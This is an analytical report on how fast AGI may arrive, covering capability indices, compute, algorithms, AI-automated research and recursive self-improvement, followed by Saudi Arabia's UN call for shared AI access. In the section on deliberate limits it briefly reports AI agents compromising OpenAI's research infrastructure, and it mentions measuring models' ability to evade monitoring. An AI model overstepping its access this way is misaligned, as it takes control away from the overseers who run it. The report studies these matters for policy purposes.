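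**Scenario sets without probabilities are hard to score.** Almost any outcome would fit a set that runs from a plateau to an intelligence explosion. The Centre considered giving odds but decided against it because it wanted policymakers to take each possibility seriously instead of asking which was likeliest. This reasoning has some merit, since an unlikely disaster can deserve more preparation than a likely inconvenience, but it still leaves a finance ministry without a guide to spending.

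Observers can partly check the scenarios against events. They could answer the nine yes-or-no questions each year and see whether the Centre had kept or discarded the resulting combination. The Centre also gives each scenario a path for the largest training run and for the automation of AI research, though it describes the figures as illustrations. It will take time to tell the scenarios apart this way, because training compute starts out growing 2.5-fold a year in Plateau and 3.5-fold in Take-off, and outsiders often have to estimate how much compute a developer used. A better compromise might be to assign probabilities to the individual drivers but not to the scenarios. Events could then prove the Centre wrong about something, and readers would have less reason to treat one scenario as the official forecast.

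## The forces that decide how fast AGI develops

AI progress speeds up when developers get more computing power to train and run models, find better algorithms, or hand part of the research to AI. It slows when they run short of electricity, money or data, or when companies or governments deliberately restrain it. As of December 2026, the main measures of AI capability are rising faster than they were three years ago, even though growth in computing hardware has slowed.

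### How fast AI is improving

The broadest public measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research institute Epoch AI. It merges many benchmarks into one score. The method, which Ho and colleagues set out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), borrows from exam design. As the explainer *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes, it puts models and benchmarks on the same scale. In the usual version of such a model, each AI system has an ability C, each benchmark has a difficulty D, and the system's expected score is

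1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))),

where a is how sharply the benchmark separates weak systems from strong ones. A system whose ability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI can therefore compare systems that took different tests, and can keep the scale going after the older tests become too easy.

The scale sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on 9 November 2026, five points above GPT-6 Astra. The record was 154 a year earlier, 20 points lower. In September, Epoch AI had estimated the trend since late 2024 at about 14 points a year. Bogaart and colleagues caution that Fable 5.2 is a single data point.

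AI progress also sped up earlier. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), Epoch AI fitted several curves to four capability measures and checked how well each curve predicted data not used to fit it. Three of the measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. On one measure, the best score began rising 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when developers turned to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. On another, the length of task that AI can complete began growing 40% faster that October.

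The ECI formula sets the spacing between points, so a rise from 150 to 170 may represent a larger or smaller gain in capability than a rise from 130 to 150. Developers also train models on the kinds of task that benchmarks contain, so progress on several measures could speed up together while performance on ordinary work lagged behind. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's office. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

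### Compute

More compute lets a developer train a bigger model, run more copies of it and test more ideas at once. Bogaart and colleagues report that the rate at which the world adds AI computing capacity is doubling every nine months, so each year's additions are about 2.5 times the previous year's. In 2023, they were about six times the previous year's. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the apparent slowdown isn't statistically significant and could reflect a lull between generations of chips.

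The size of a training run has turned out to be a poor guide to how good the model is. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that the company had trained most of the year's Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations. He attributed many recent gains to algorithms and said outsiders generally overestimate Anthropic's training compute, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet IT之家.

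Anthropic endorsed a threshold of 10^26 training operations as a starting point for regulation when it backed SB 53, a California AI law. Since June it has recommended 10^25. A treaty that capped training runs at the older figure would have missed some of the most capable models of 2026.

It also weakens one of the signals in the Centre for Future Generations' scenarios, the size of the largest training runs. If those runs stopped growing, AI might have hit a plateau, or developers might have found ways to keep improving it without larger runs. McCandlish still considers compute an important foundation for AI research, since the experiments before a final training run need chips too.

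### Better algorithms

A better algorithm gets the same result from less compute. Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take fewer than 2 × 10^25 a year from now. Combined with 2.5-fold growth in hardware, this would increase effective compute about 15-fold a year, somewhat above the tenfold figure that Genewein and colleagues use. The true figure for training is probably lower, because many of the new chips are used to serve customers.

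In November and December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published a more direct measure, pretraining loss. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts. Researchers often express the loss as perplexity. A perplexity of 4 means that the model's prediction of the next piece of text is, on average, as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely options.

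OpenAI tested 13 of its models, going back to GPT-3.5, on a fixed set of text from its own codebase. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation group METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that the decline in the logarithm of perplexity sped up sharply in February 2026, from about 0.022 a year to about 0.156, seven times as fast. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity had been falling 2% a year and then fell 14% a year.

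Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that the other capability measures haven't sped up nearly as much, and that researchers disagree on why. It gives METR's range for the acceleration as four to ten times. One possible explanation is that OpenAI's newer models trained on more code like OpenAI's own, which would make them better at predicting the codebase used in the test without improving them as much at anything else. The period of rapid improvement is also less than a year long.

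Anthropic's curve suggests that something similar is happening elsewhere. It includes three unreleased models, from August, September and November 2026. The November model had a much lower loss than its predecessors and scored well above Fable 5.2 on Anthropic's internal capability index, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Public models are therefore some months behind the state of AI.

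Pretraining loss also doesn't reflect the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining, as Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earns a good grade. In Kaplan's data, three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the internal index, Radar Digital reports. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its reasoning model o3 but scored 137, while o3 scored 149. These comparisons are rough because the companies measure loss on different text and the index results come from different test settings, but they are still good evidence that capability can rise for a while without any progress in pretraining.

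### AI that does AI research

The third force, recursive self-improvement, is the most likely to change the pace abruptly. Fortune (2026) describes it as the use of AI models to design and build the next, more capable generation with little human help. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic wrote that it had not reached this point and that reaching it was not inevitable, but that it could happen sooner than most institutions are ready for.

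OpenAI has published the most detail about how far the process has gone. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), it announced that it had met its goal of building an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. Until June, OpenAI's researchers had put in more hours than their AI agents. By mid-August, the agents were doing 3.1 workdays of effort for every human workday. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at list prices that month, and OpenAI's November follow-up put the figure at $2,400. Some used up to $23,000 a day, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026).

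Spending shows only how much researchers use AI. OpenAI's estimates of how often agents complete a task without human help are more informative. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these figures:

| Research task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Would take a person 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
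| Monitoring training runs | not given | 79% |
| Writing code that runs models for users | not given | 25% |

The gains are large but uneven, as the bottom two rows show, and this unevenness limits the overall speed-up. If agents made three-quarters of a researcher's work instantaneous, the remaining quarter would take as long as before, so research could go at most four times as fast. OpenAI likewise warns that the tasks hardest to automate will take up more of its researchers' time and become the main bottlenecks. High-level planning, which decides what everyone else works on, still accounts for very little of what its agents produce. In the six months to July, people also had to step in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully.

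Anthropic's engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025, but this doesn't make AI improve eight times as fast. METR, an outside evaluator, tried to measure the real effect in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It had unusually close access to the company, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Two days after METR published, the newsletter writer Linford (2026) wrote in *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles* that evaluators had found the company's pace had doubled. Linford may have been referring to METR's assessment. A doubling would be a big effect, though far smaller than the growth in code.

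Better public data would help, since outsiders can't check redacted evidence. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies report how much of their AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee the agents and what they use their compute for. METR's own tests may not fill the gap for long. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

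### A simple model of the feedback loop

Whether AI research feeds on itself depends on two things, how much extra effort helps and how quickly the remaining problems get harder. Let A be the level of AI technology and R the amount of research effort. A common model sets the growth rate of A proportional to

R^λ · A^(−β).

The exponent λ measures the return on effort. If λ is 1, twice the effort gives twice the growth. If it is 0.5, twice the effort gives only 41% more growth, perhaps because researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how much harder progress becomes as technology improves. If β is 1, each doubling of A halves the growth from the same effort.

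With a fixed number of human researchers, R stays constant and growth slows as A rises. If AI does all the research, and R rises in proportion to A because better AI means more and better researchers, the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β). Progress then accelerates if λ exceeds β, but slows if λ is less than β, even though AI is doing all the work. For example, when A has quadrupled, the growth rate has doubled if λ − β = 0.5 and halved if λ − β = −0.5.

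The next table starts each case with a quadrupling that takes 12 months.

| | λ − β = 0.5 | λ − β = 0 | λ − β = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quadrupling | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
| Third | 3 months | 12 months | 48 months |
| Time until A is 64 times higher | 21 months | 36 months | 84 months |

In the first column the steps keep halving, so A would become infinite after 24 months. In reality, chips, electricity or good ideas would run out first and the model would no longer apply, but AI could change a great deal before then.

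Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought uses a single number, r, for the same test. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026), he estimates r as the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs. In the model above, A grows at a steady rate only if the gains from extra effort exactly offset the growing difficulty, which happens only when A's growth rate divided by R's equals λ/β. So r equals λ/β, and it is above 1 when λ exceeds β.

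**What r might be.** Davidson's numbers are illustrative, and he asks AI companies to publish the data needed for a real estimate. A rough calculation shows that r depends heavily on how fast research inputs grow. If algorithms improve sixfold a year, r is above 1 as long as inputs grow less than sixfold. If inputs grew 2.5-fold, like new computing capacity, r would be about 2 (the logarithm of 6 divided by the logarithm of 2.5). If they grew tenfold, r would be about 0.8. It isn't obvious how to count the inputs, because OpenAI's agents went from doing less total work than its human staff to doing three times as much in under three months.

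**The objection from fixed compute.** A company can copy an AI researcher in minutes, but it can't add data centres that quickly. If experiments need chips and the number of chips is fixed, a million AI researchers might spend most of their time waiting for them. In the model, suppose research effort depends equally on AI labour and compute, so that R rises only with the square root of A. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ/2 − β). With λ = 1 and β = 0.5, progress would accelerate if research effort depended only on labour. With compute fixed, it continues at the same pace, and with a slightly higher β it slows.

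One reply is that if each experiment needs less compute as algorithms improve, the same data centre can run more of them, and the loop may recover. This works only if researchers can learn what they need from small experiments, and sometimes they can't. Davidson gives a hypothetical example about mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of a model for each piece of text. It might make training 1.1 times as efficient in a run of 10^20 operations, but four times as efficient in a run of 10^25. Past estimates of algorithmic progress include gains of this kind, which appeared only because training runs kept growing. With compute fixed, much of that gain would disappear.

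Davidson agrees that this lowers r and tries to estimate by how much. In another invented example, a company trains a model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. The old algorithms would need 10^26 operations to match the 2026 model, so the new ones look 3.3 times as efficient. But if the company tested the new algorithms at the 2025 scale, the old ones might need only 2.5 × 10^25 operations to match them, a 2.5-fold improvement. Measured in logarithms, this smaller gain cuts r by about a quarter. The explosion would still happen if r fell from 2 to 1.5, but it would fizzle out if r fell from 1.2 to about 0.9.

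He expects the real correction to be smaller, because companies probably measure their algorithms every few months, which leaves little time for compute to grow between measurements. This guess about companies' internal practices is a reasonable answer to the point about scale, but it doesn't settle how long AI researchers would have to wait for experiments to finish.

### Energy, money, data and deliberate limits

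Shortages of power or money would probably show up first as slower growth in new computing capacity. The fall from sixfold to 2.5-fold growth may partly reflect such shortages, though very fast growth is also easier from a small base.

Even if each dollar bought 40% more computing every year, increasing new capacity 2.5-fold annually would require spending to rise by almost 80% a year, or about 18-fold in five years. Revenue would have to rise too, or investors would have to keep covering the difference. In early December 2026, Radar Digital reported that OpenAI's revenue had stagnated and that forecasts showed the company burning $45 billion in cash. A funding shortage is therefore one of the more plausible reasons progress could slow.

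Data centres also need land, electricity and local consent. In November 2026, US voters sided against them in nearly all of the 41 local ballot measures CNBC counted. Opponents cited utility bills and water use. Linford's newsletter reported that the Nasdaq 100 share index lost about $1.8 trillion after the votes. Developers can build elsewhere, so local opposition is more likely to delay construction and raise its cost than to stop it.

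Data looks like less of a constraint than it did. A shortage of good training text should make pretraining loss level off, but at OpenAI that loss has been falling faster. Reinforcement learning also lets a model improve by practicing on tasks that developers can generate. But it works best where a computer can check the answer, so data could still hold AI back in work where good results are hard to grade.

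Companies can also slow themselves down. On 20 July 2026, OpenAI shut down a training service after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, then restored the service with tighter restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In August it restricted GPT-6 Astra further because of evidence that it might have critical hacking abilities. Computing for Astra-class models fell by another 59% over the next week, but about 85% of the freed computing went to other models. Limiting one model may therefore do little to slow the company overall.

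OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that labs adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and not cross a limit until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan welcomes the idea but worries that a cap on pretraining alone would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which could create other safety problems. Anthropic would rather combine measures of what finished models can do, how well they can evade monitoring and how much AI research is done by AI, and have outside evaluators check the results. Such limits could change the pace more than any shortage, but only if all the main developers adopt them.

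### Claims that AGI has arrived

In September 2026, Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, said that "AGI has arrived". Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called the release of GPT-6 Astra the beginning of "the AGI era" and said that, for him personally, "I do think we're there." Both men sell products that benefit from the claim, which doesn't make them wrong but is a good reason to look for a test.

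The AGI Society points out that there is no generally accepted definition of AGI. Astra's results are strong but uneven. OpenAI reports that it scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, which consists of extremely hard mathematics problems, but 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, and 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests command-line work. Astra also did very well on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar environments, but the organisers warn that even a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI.

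Some tests researchers have proposed would be hard to pass with software alone, such as one that requires a robot to make coffee. Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage proposed ten very different tasks and would accept success on at least eight as strong evidence of generality. For Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, the AGI Society had to rely on evidence from earlier GPT models.

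The study also warns against adding up the abilities of different systems. Within days of the claims, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to OpenAI, a more capable internal model generated the proposed proof, and Astra formalised and checked it. The work is evidence of what OpenAI can build, but it doesn't show that Astra could have produced such a proof itself.

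AI researchers disagree just as widely. Musser quotes Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, who argues that AGI arrived with the first language models because they could do things nobody had trained them to do. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, thinks a truly intelligent system wouldn't need to consume the whole internet to learn. Ben Goertzel, another pioneer of the field, finds that Astra only does faster what he could do himself, and that it lacks a creative spark. Researchers haven't settled the argument since the later Fable 5.2 appeared. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that the academic Ethan Mollick calls it "almost" AGI, or "jagged AGI", meaning AI that is brilliant at some tasks and weak at others.

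### Forecasts from Google DeepMind's founders

In October 2026, The Free Press Journal reported that Demis Hassabis expected AGI in two to three years, or between late 2028 and late 2029. He said he was "updating nearer and nearer". He has also proposed an unusually demanding test for AGI, in which a system trained only on what people knew in 1911 would have to derive general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915.

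His co-founder Shane Legg has an earlier forecast for what he calls "Minimal AGI". On 25 November 2026, according to Digg, Legg put the chance of it arriving before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%. His term suggests a lower standard, so the two forecasts don't necessarily conflict. OpenAI's date of March 2028 for an automated AI researcher is a company goal, so it is weaker evidence of what its staff think is likely.

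Hassabis and Legg can see unreleased models, so they have better information than most outsiders. But they also work for a company whose value depends partly on AGI being near. A government could reasonably treat their dates as a serious possibility without basing its central plan on them. Even by Legg's estimate, there is about a one in three chance that Minimal AGI will not exist by the start of 2028.

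### The scenarios that still fit

A scenario in which AI had already hit a plateau by 2026 is now very hard to defend, given the ECI record, the drop in pretraining loss and the share of short research tasks that agents finish alone, which doubled in seven months. A later plateau is still possible because hardware growth has slowed, costs are very high and investors could lose patience. A planner who wants a slow scenario should therefore probably start the slowdown around 2028 and give it a financial cause.

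The later expert forecasts in SDAIA's 2025 study, which place AGI between 2040 and 2060, are also open to doubt if AGI is defined loosely, because it may already exist by that definition. They are easier to defend if AGI must learn as efficiently as Bach wants or do physical work as reliably as people do.

If training runs below 10^26 operations can advance the frontier, more companies could afford one. We then need to revise some scenarios too, namely those in which a few companies control AI because only they can afford giant runs. But McCandlish believes Anthropic trains its models more efficiently than its competitors do, and it keeps most of its methods secret. Control could therefore stay concentrated because know-how is harder for a latecomer to buy than chips.

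Runaway progress is still an open question. AI already speeds up AI research, but people make the main decisions, and nobody outside the labs has the data to tell whether r is above 1. The same evidence also fits steady but very fast progress. SDAIA finished its scenarios before OpenAI and Anthropic published their loss curves, so it couldn't have used them to choose between these two possibilities. If OpenAI has its automated researcher by March 2028 and algorithmic progress speeds up while compute grows no faster than before, the case for runaway progress will look much stronger.

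## The Saudi call for partnership and the gaps it names

On 6 July 2026, the Saudi communications minister, Abdullah Alswaha, told the United Nations in Geneva that two countries hold 90% of the world's AI computing power. He asked other governments to treat AI as a basic need and presented the kingdom as their partner in spreading it. His appeal was about who controls the technology, which a scenario for AGI has to specify as well as when AGI arrives. He doesn't appear to have promised a sum of money or a share of computing time, or to have set a deadline.

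### The speech in Geneva

Alswaha led the Saudi delegation, which included SDAIA's president, Al-Ghamdi, and representatives of the kingdom's Human Rights Commission, according to Okaz. The fullest accounts of his speech are a report in Okaz and the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*, a machine-made transcript of the day's plenary. The transcript is not an official record and gives the minister's surname as "Al-Zawahiri", so its exact wording may be wrong in places.

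Each country had three minutes to speak. Alswaha opened with a verse of the Quran about people of different rank serving one another, and took it to mean that countries should complement each other's efforts instead of competing. He asked whether the UN accepted a future in which two countries hold nearly all the compute and intellectual property in AI. He said that the internet had been declared essential in the same room ten years earlier, and that governments had then failed collectively. He wanted them to declare AI an "existential necessity" before they failed again.

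Okaz reports a different request, that the world should work to make access to AI a human right. This would go further than a declaration of necessity, which obliges nobody to do anything. A human right gives governments duties, and people can complain when a government neglects them. Neither version specifies what people should have access to. Access could mean a free chatbot on a phone, or it could require at least enough chips to train a national model.

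The offer was also general. Alswaha said the kingdom would use its location, digital infrastructure and strength in energy to connect East with West and North with South. He committed the kingdom to developing language models for the Arab and Islamic world. He also pointed to the Digital Cooperation Organization (DCO), an intergovernmental body that Saudi Arabia helped found, as a way to bring good AI tools to more than a billion people.

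A month earlier, the Saudi ambassador to the UN had told the organisation that member states should play the central role in governing AI and that each country's sovereign rights deserved respect, according to Riyadh Daily. Taking the two statements together, Saudi Arabia is asking for wider access to the technology while leaving the rules mostly to national governments. This is looser cooperation than the coordinated regulation that SDAIA's 2025 study recommended.

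SDAIA itself spent the week on ethics. Al-Ghamdi discussed partnerships on ethical AI policies with UNESCO's director-general, Khaled El-Enany, according to Arab News' *Saudi, UNESCO officials discuss AI cooperation* (2026). SDAIA ran a side session with the DCO and a Saudi-backed research centre on AI ethics. At the session, the DCO (2026) launched a guidebook on ethical AI for policymakers, which seems to be the most finished product of the Saudi programme in Geneva.

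### What the UN Global Dialogue can decide

Governments promised the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 UN agreement on technology, and the General Assembly created it in 2025 with resolution 79/325. It is meant to let governments, companies, researchers and civil society discuss international cooperation and share what works. eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* adds that the Dialogue should help close digital divides between and within countries. The Dialogue can't pass binding rules or hand out money.

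The first session took place on 6 and 7 July, alongside the ITU's AI for Good summit. All 193 UN members could take part. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* gives the turnout as 163 national delegations and more than 3,000 people, while *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), puts it at over 170 countries and 4,200 people. The organisers may have counted registrations in one case and arrivals in the other.

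The Dialogue's evidence comes from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a 40-member body co-chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa. The panel presented its preliminary report on the first morning. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) explain in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that the co-chairs made no policy recommendations because they thought recommendations would politicise the evidence. This is a sensible way to protect a scientific body, but it leaves governments to draw the conclusions in a forum that has no power to act on them.

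The mandates also differ. The panel has a three-year mandate, while the Dialogue has only one session left under its current one, in New York in May 2027. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) warns that a new UN secretary-general could let the Dialogue lose direction, though not abolish it, since the General Assembly created it.

The July session ended with a summary by the co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, rather than an agreement for governments to sign. The summary's main idea was a "Dialogue of Dialogues", which would connect existing AI initiatives without creating a new regulator. Chatham House compares this to the UN's climate science panel, its civil aviation agency and the World Health Organization. The aviation comparison overstates the proposal, because that agency adopts detailed technical standards and checks whether countries follow them.

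At the opening, UN secretary-general António Guterres announced that more than 20 countries had nominated centres for a UN-supported network on AI training and capacity. He said he would soon send the General Assembly his recommendations for a Global Fund for AI, which would pay for skills, data and affordable compute. He also proposed a pledge requiring companies to prove that any AI system children can access is safe for them.

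The consultations beforehand drew over 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, according to Tanner and colleagues. Most other groups ranked safety first. Alswaha's speech closely fits the governments' pattern, since both accounts of the speech are mainly about access and hardly mention how advanced AI might go wrong.

### Compute

Alswaha's 90% figure has good support. The scientific panel found that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15%. The panel's numbers leave out smaller machines, so the two countries' share of all AI compute could be somewhat different. They also don't cover intellectual property, to which Alswaha seems to have applied the same percentage.

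Mohamed Menfi, who chairs Libya's Presidential Council, told the plenary that Africa has 1.4 billion people and fewer than 2% of the world's data centres. Africa's share of AI compute could well be even smaller, because data centres vary so much in size.

Sharing a big machine helps because few research groups need one all year. Suppose each of six countries needs 1,000 chips for two months a year. If each buys its own, they pay for 6,000 chips that stand idle ten months a year, when 1,000 would be enough if they took turns. The hard parts are agreeing on who goes first, where the machine sits and whose law covers the data on it.

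The clearest success is the EU's EuroHPC programme, which since 2018 has bought supercomputers jointly with member states and given researchers time on them. Its members already had a common budget and common courts, which most groups of countries lack. Chatham House also points to Brazil's AI plan, which supports 100 research projects with Latin American and African partners, and to an African "AI factory" initiative that prices its services in local currencies, which protects users when their currency falls against the dollar. Chatham House gives no figures for the computing time these schemes have delivered, so for now they mainly show intentions rather than results.

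A shared computing cluster also quickly becomes small relative to new capacity. The AI computing capacity added worldwide each year is growing about 2.5-fold a year, so a cluster equal to 1% of one year's additions would equal only 0.16% of the additions two years later. A compute partnership therefore needs a growing budget, and a single donation would mostly bring publicity.

Saudi Arabia would contribute scale. Alswaha said the kingdom aimed to reach 6 gigawatts of capacity and that the world would need more than 80. MCIT's *World Bank 2026 Report Highlights Saudi Arabia's Progress in AI Investment* (2026) puts Saudi data-centre capacity at 467 megawatts in the first quarter of 2026, so the goal is nearly 13 times as much. Capacity grew by about 60% a year from 2021 to 2025. If the goal counts the same kind of capacity, Saudi Arabia would reach it in about 2031 at that pace.

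Data centres in Saudi Arabia would make the world's compute less concentrated in two countries. They would help a Kenyan university only if it could afford to use them, and Alswaha reserved no share for poorer countries. Other governments present had similar plans. The United Arab Emirates said it was already investing in AI infrastructure in Africa and South America, Qatar announced a global AI coalition, and Kazakhstan described a site for at least 1 gigawatt. Competition among these would-be partners could get poorer countries better terms than any single offer.

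### Data and language

This gap is harder to measure. The best available proxy is the number of people who are offline. Costa Rica's technology minister, Paula Bogantes Zamora, told the plenary that 2.2 billion people were still offline in 2025. They leave little text behind, so AI models learn little about their languages or lives. The proxy is incomplete because plenty of languages with many speakers online also have too little good text.

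Kenya's minister, William Gitau, complained that many AI systems don't reflect African languages or circumstances. Lesotho's deputy prime minister disputed the usual explanation that data is lacking, saying many African countries have it, but in scattered and unstructured public records that AI can't use. If that is right, some of the work is cheap. For example, a health ministry can standardise its clinic records without buying chips, though it would need privacy rules before letting anyone train AI on them.

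The other fear is that someone else will profit from a country's data by charging it to use a product made partly from its own records. The South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, warns in its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) of dependence on foreign AI systems, including ones that companies have trained on a country's national data.

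Open models offer one solution. Anyone with modest hardware can train one further on local text and run it at home. China's minister said DeepSeek and another Chinese family of open models had cut the cost of using AI. Portugal has built its own open model, Amália, for its language and culture. The panel's Song Haitao welcomed open source as a chance for developing countries but said it wasn't a solution to everything. A country that adapts another developer's model still depends on that developer to release the next one, and on its own engineers to find the model's weaknesses.

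The Saudi offer makes the most sense for language. According to MCIT, the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* describes a path on which countries first adopt existing AI tools, then adapt them to local languages and institutions, and only later develop advanced systems. A strong Arabic model would help dozens of countries with the second step if it were open, but it would be much less useful if the kingdom kept the weights private and sold access. Okaz's account does not mention openness or price.

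### Skills

The UN has many AI training schemes, but they are poorly coordinated. The United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, a transcript of the second day, records a count of 623 AI capacity-building initiatives across 66 UN bodies. Only 87 of them, or 14%, involve more than one body. The count also found 508 AI tools and 498 research products, but only 152 entries for training and the reporting of results. So the UN has been better at producing material than at teaching people to use it or checking whether they learned.

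The UN responded by relaunching an online hub that lists what each body offers, including fellowships and contact points. The hub should save officials some time, but it doesn't increase the number of teachers.

National programmes have more definite targets. Kenya plans to train 20,000 public officers by 2027 with a course from UNESCO and Oxford, and Uzbekistan has a scheme called Five Million AI Leaders. Targets like these measure course attendance. A better test would be whether a trained regulator can, a year later, read a safety report and spot what a company left out.

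Partnerships can also widen the gap when they move people instead of teaching them. MCIT reports that in 2025 Saudi Arabia had one of the highest net inflows of AI professionals per 10,000 LinkedIn members, along with Luxembourg, Australia and Switzerland. This means other countries lost AI professionals, but MCIT doesn't say which ones. If many came from Egypt or Pakistan, the kingdom would be widening a gap that its minister had promised to close. Scholarships that bring students home again, or research posts shared between two universities, would do less harm.

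### Investment

Guterres told the plenary that private investment in AI infrastructure had approached half a trillion dollars in the previous year, and he called public investment in AI capacity for developing countries "a rounding error" by comparison. Bogantes Zamora added that Latin America and the Caribbean have 660 million people but have attracted just 1% of global AI investment. The region has about 8% of the world's population, so its share of investment is roughly an eighth of its share of population. By contrast, the World Bank ranks Saudi Arabia among the top ten countries for private AI investment, according to MCIT.

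Even at $5 billion, the Global Fund for AI would equal only about 1% of a year's private infrastructure spending. A fund of that size could still matter if it paid for things private investors neglect, such as public datasets or regulators' salaries, and left data centres to the market.

Its weak point is that contributions would be voluntary. Even the G77 and China, the main negotiating group of developing countries at the UN, asked only for voluntary financing. The Digital Solidarity Fund, which opened in Geneva in 2005 to help poorer countries get online, also relied on voluntary money and closed within a few years.

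A speaker from the Inter-American Development Bank proposed blended finance, in which a public lender takes on part of the risk so that private investors accept projects they would otherwise refuse. This suits data centres and cables, which earn income, but works poorly for training teachers or teaching civil servants to question algorithms, which brings in no fees.

### A say in the rules

The scientific panel found that the Global South remains largely shut out of both developing and governing AI, as Arab News' *Global South excluded from AI governance, UN warns* (2026) reported. According to Chatham House, the panel also identified over 40 types of AI governance instrument worldwide and described governance as largely voluntary and concentrated in companies. A government that wanted influence over all of these instruments would need a large staff to attend the meetings. Song said the panel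 itself lacked evidence from the Global South, so its findings rest mostly on evidence from richer countries.

The Dialogue gave every government a seat, but not necessarily influence. At three minutes each, 163 delegations would need about eight hours to speak once. The organisers switched off microphones when time ran out, and Uruguay's representative, who was speaking for the G77 and China, was cut off before she finished her fourth and last proposal.

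Common standards may help smaller countries more than speeches do. If several governments accept the same test results, a developer in Nairobi can prove its product safe once and sell it in all of them. Costa Rica suggested reaching "minimum viable interoperability" by 2027. Chatham House thinks governments could get there with shared terms, comparable risk categories, consistent documents, compatible incident reports and tests in many languages. Much of the appeal of these measures is that they are mundane enough to survive a dispute between the United States and China.

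Governments have had mixed results with such standards, which have been easier to announce than to follow through on. The EU's AI Act has become a model for other countries, but the EU has delayed its obligations for high-risk systems by 16 months. The G7 countries updated the reporting framework of their Hiroshima AI Process in May 2026, but their leaders left the process out of their summit texts in June. Southeast Asian governments are still working on a digital economy agreement with common rules for data.

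### The Riyadh forum and other follow-up

The Saudi appeal had its first big test at home. SDAIA and UNESCO held the fourth UNESCO Global Forum on the Ethics of AI in Riyadh from 14 to 17 September (Asharq Al-Awsat, *Delegations Arrive in Riyadh for UNESCO Global Forum on AI Ethics*, 2026). At the opening, Al-Ghamdi urged countries to work together and turn shared principles into action (Hassan, *‘Turn shared principles into action,’ Saudi AI chief tells UNESCO forum*, 2026).

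He had a good point, because governments have already agreed on principles several times. But no known pledge from the forum includes a sum or a deadline. As host, Saudi Arabia was well placed to make one. For example, it could have offered foreign researchers a fixed amount of computing time and published how much they used.

The funding with a stated amount came from the United States and had a different purpose. On 1 July the State Department invited bids for three agreements worth between $1 million and $50 million each, according to Tanner and colleagues. The agreements would fund a system to speed up trusted shipments of chips, AI equipment and critical minerals, starting with Panama's ports and customs. This may make supply chains safer, but it won't provide chips to countries that can't afford them.

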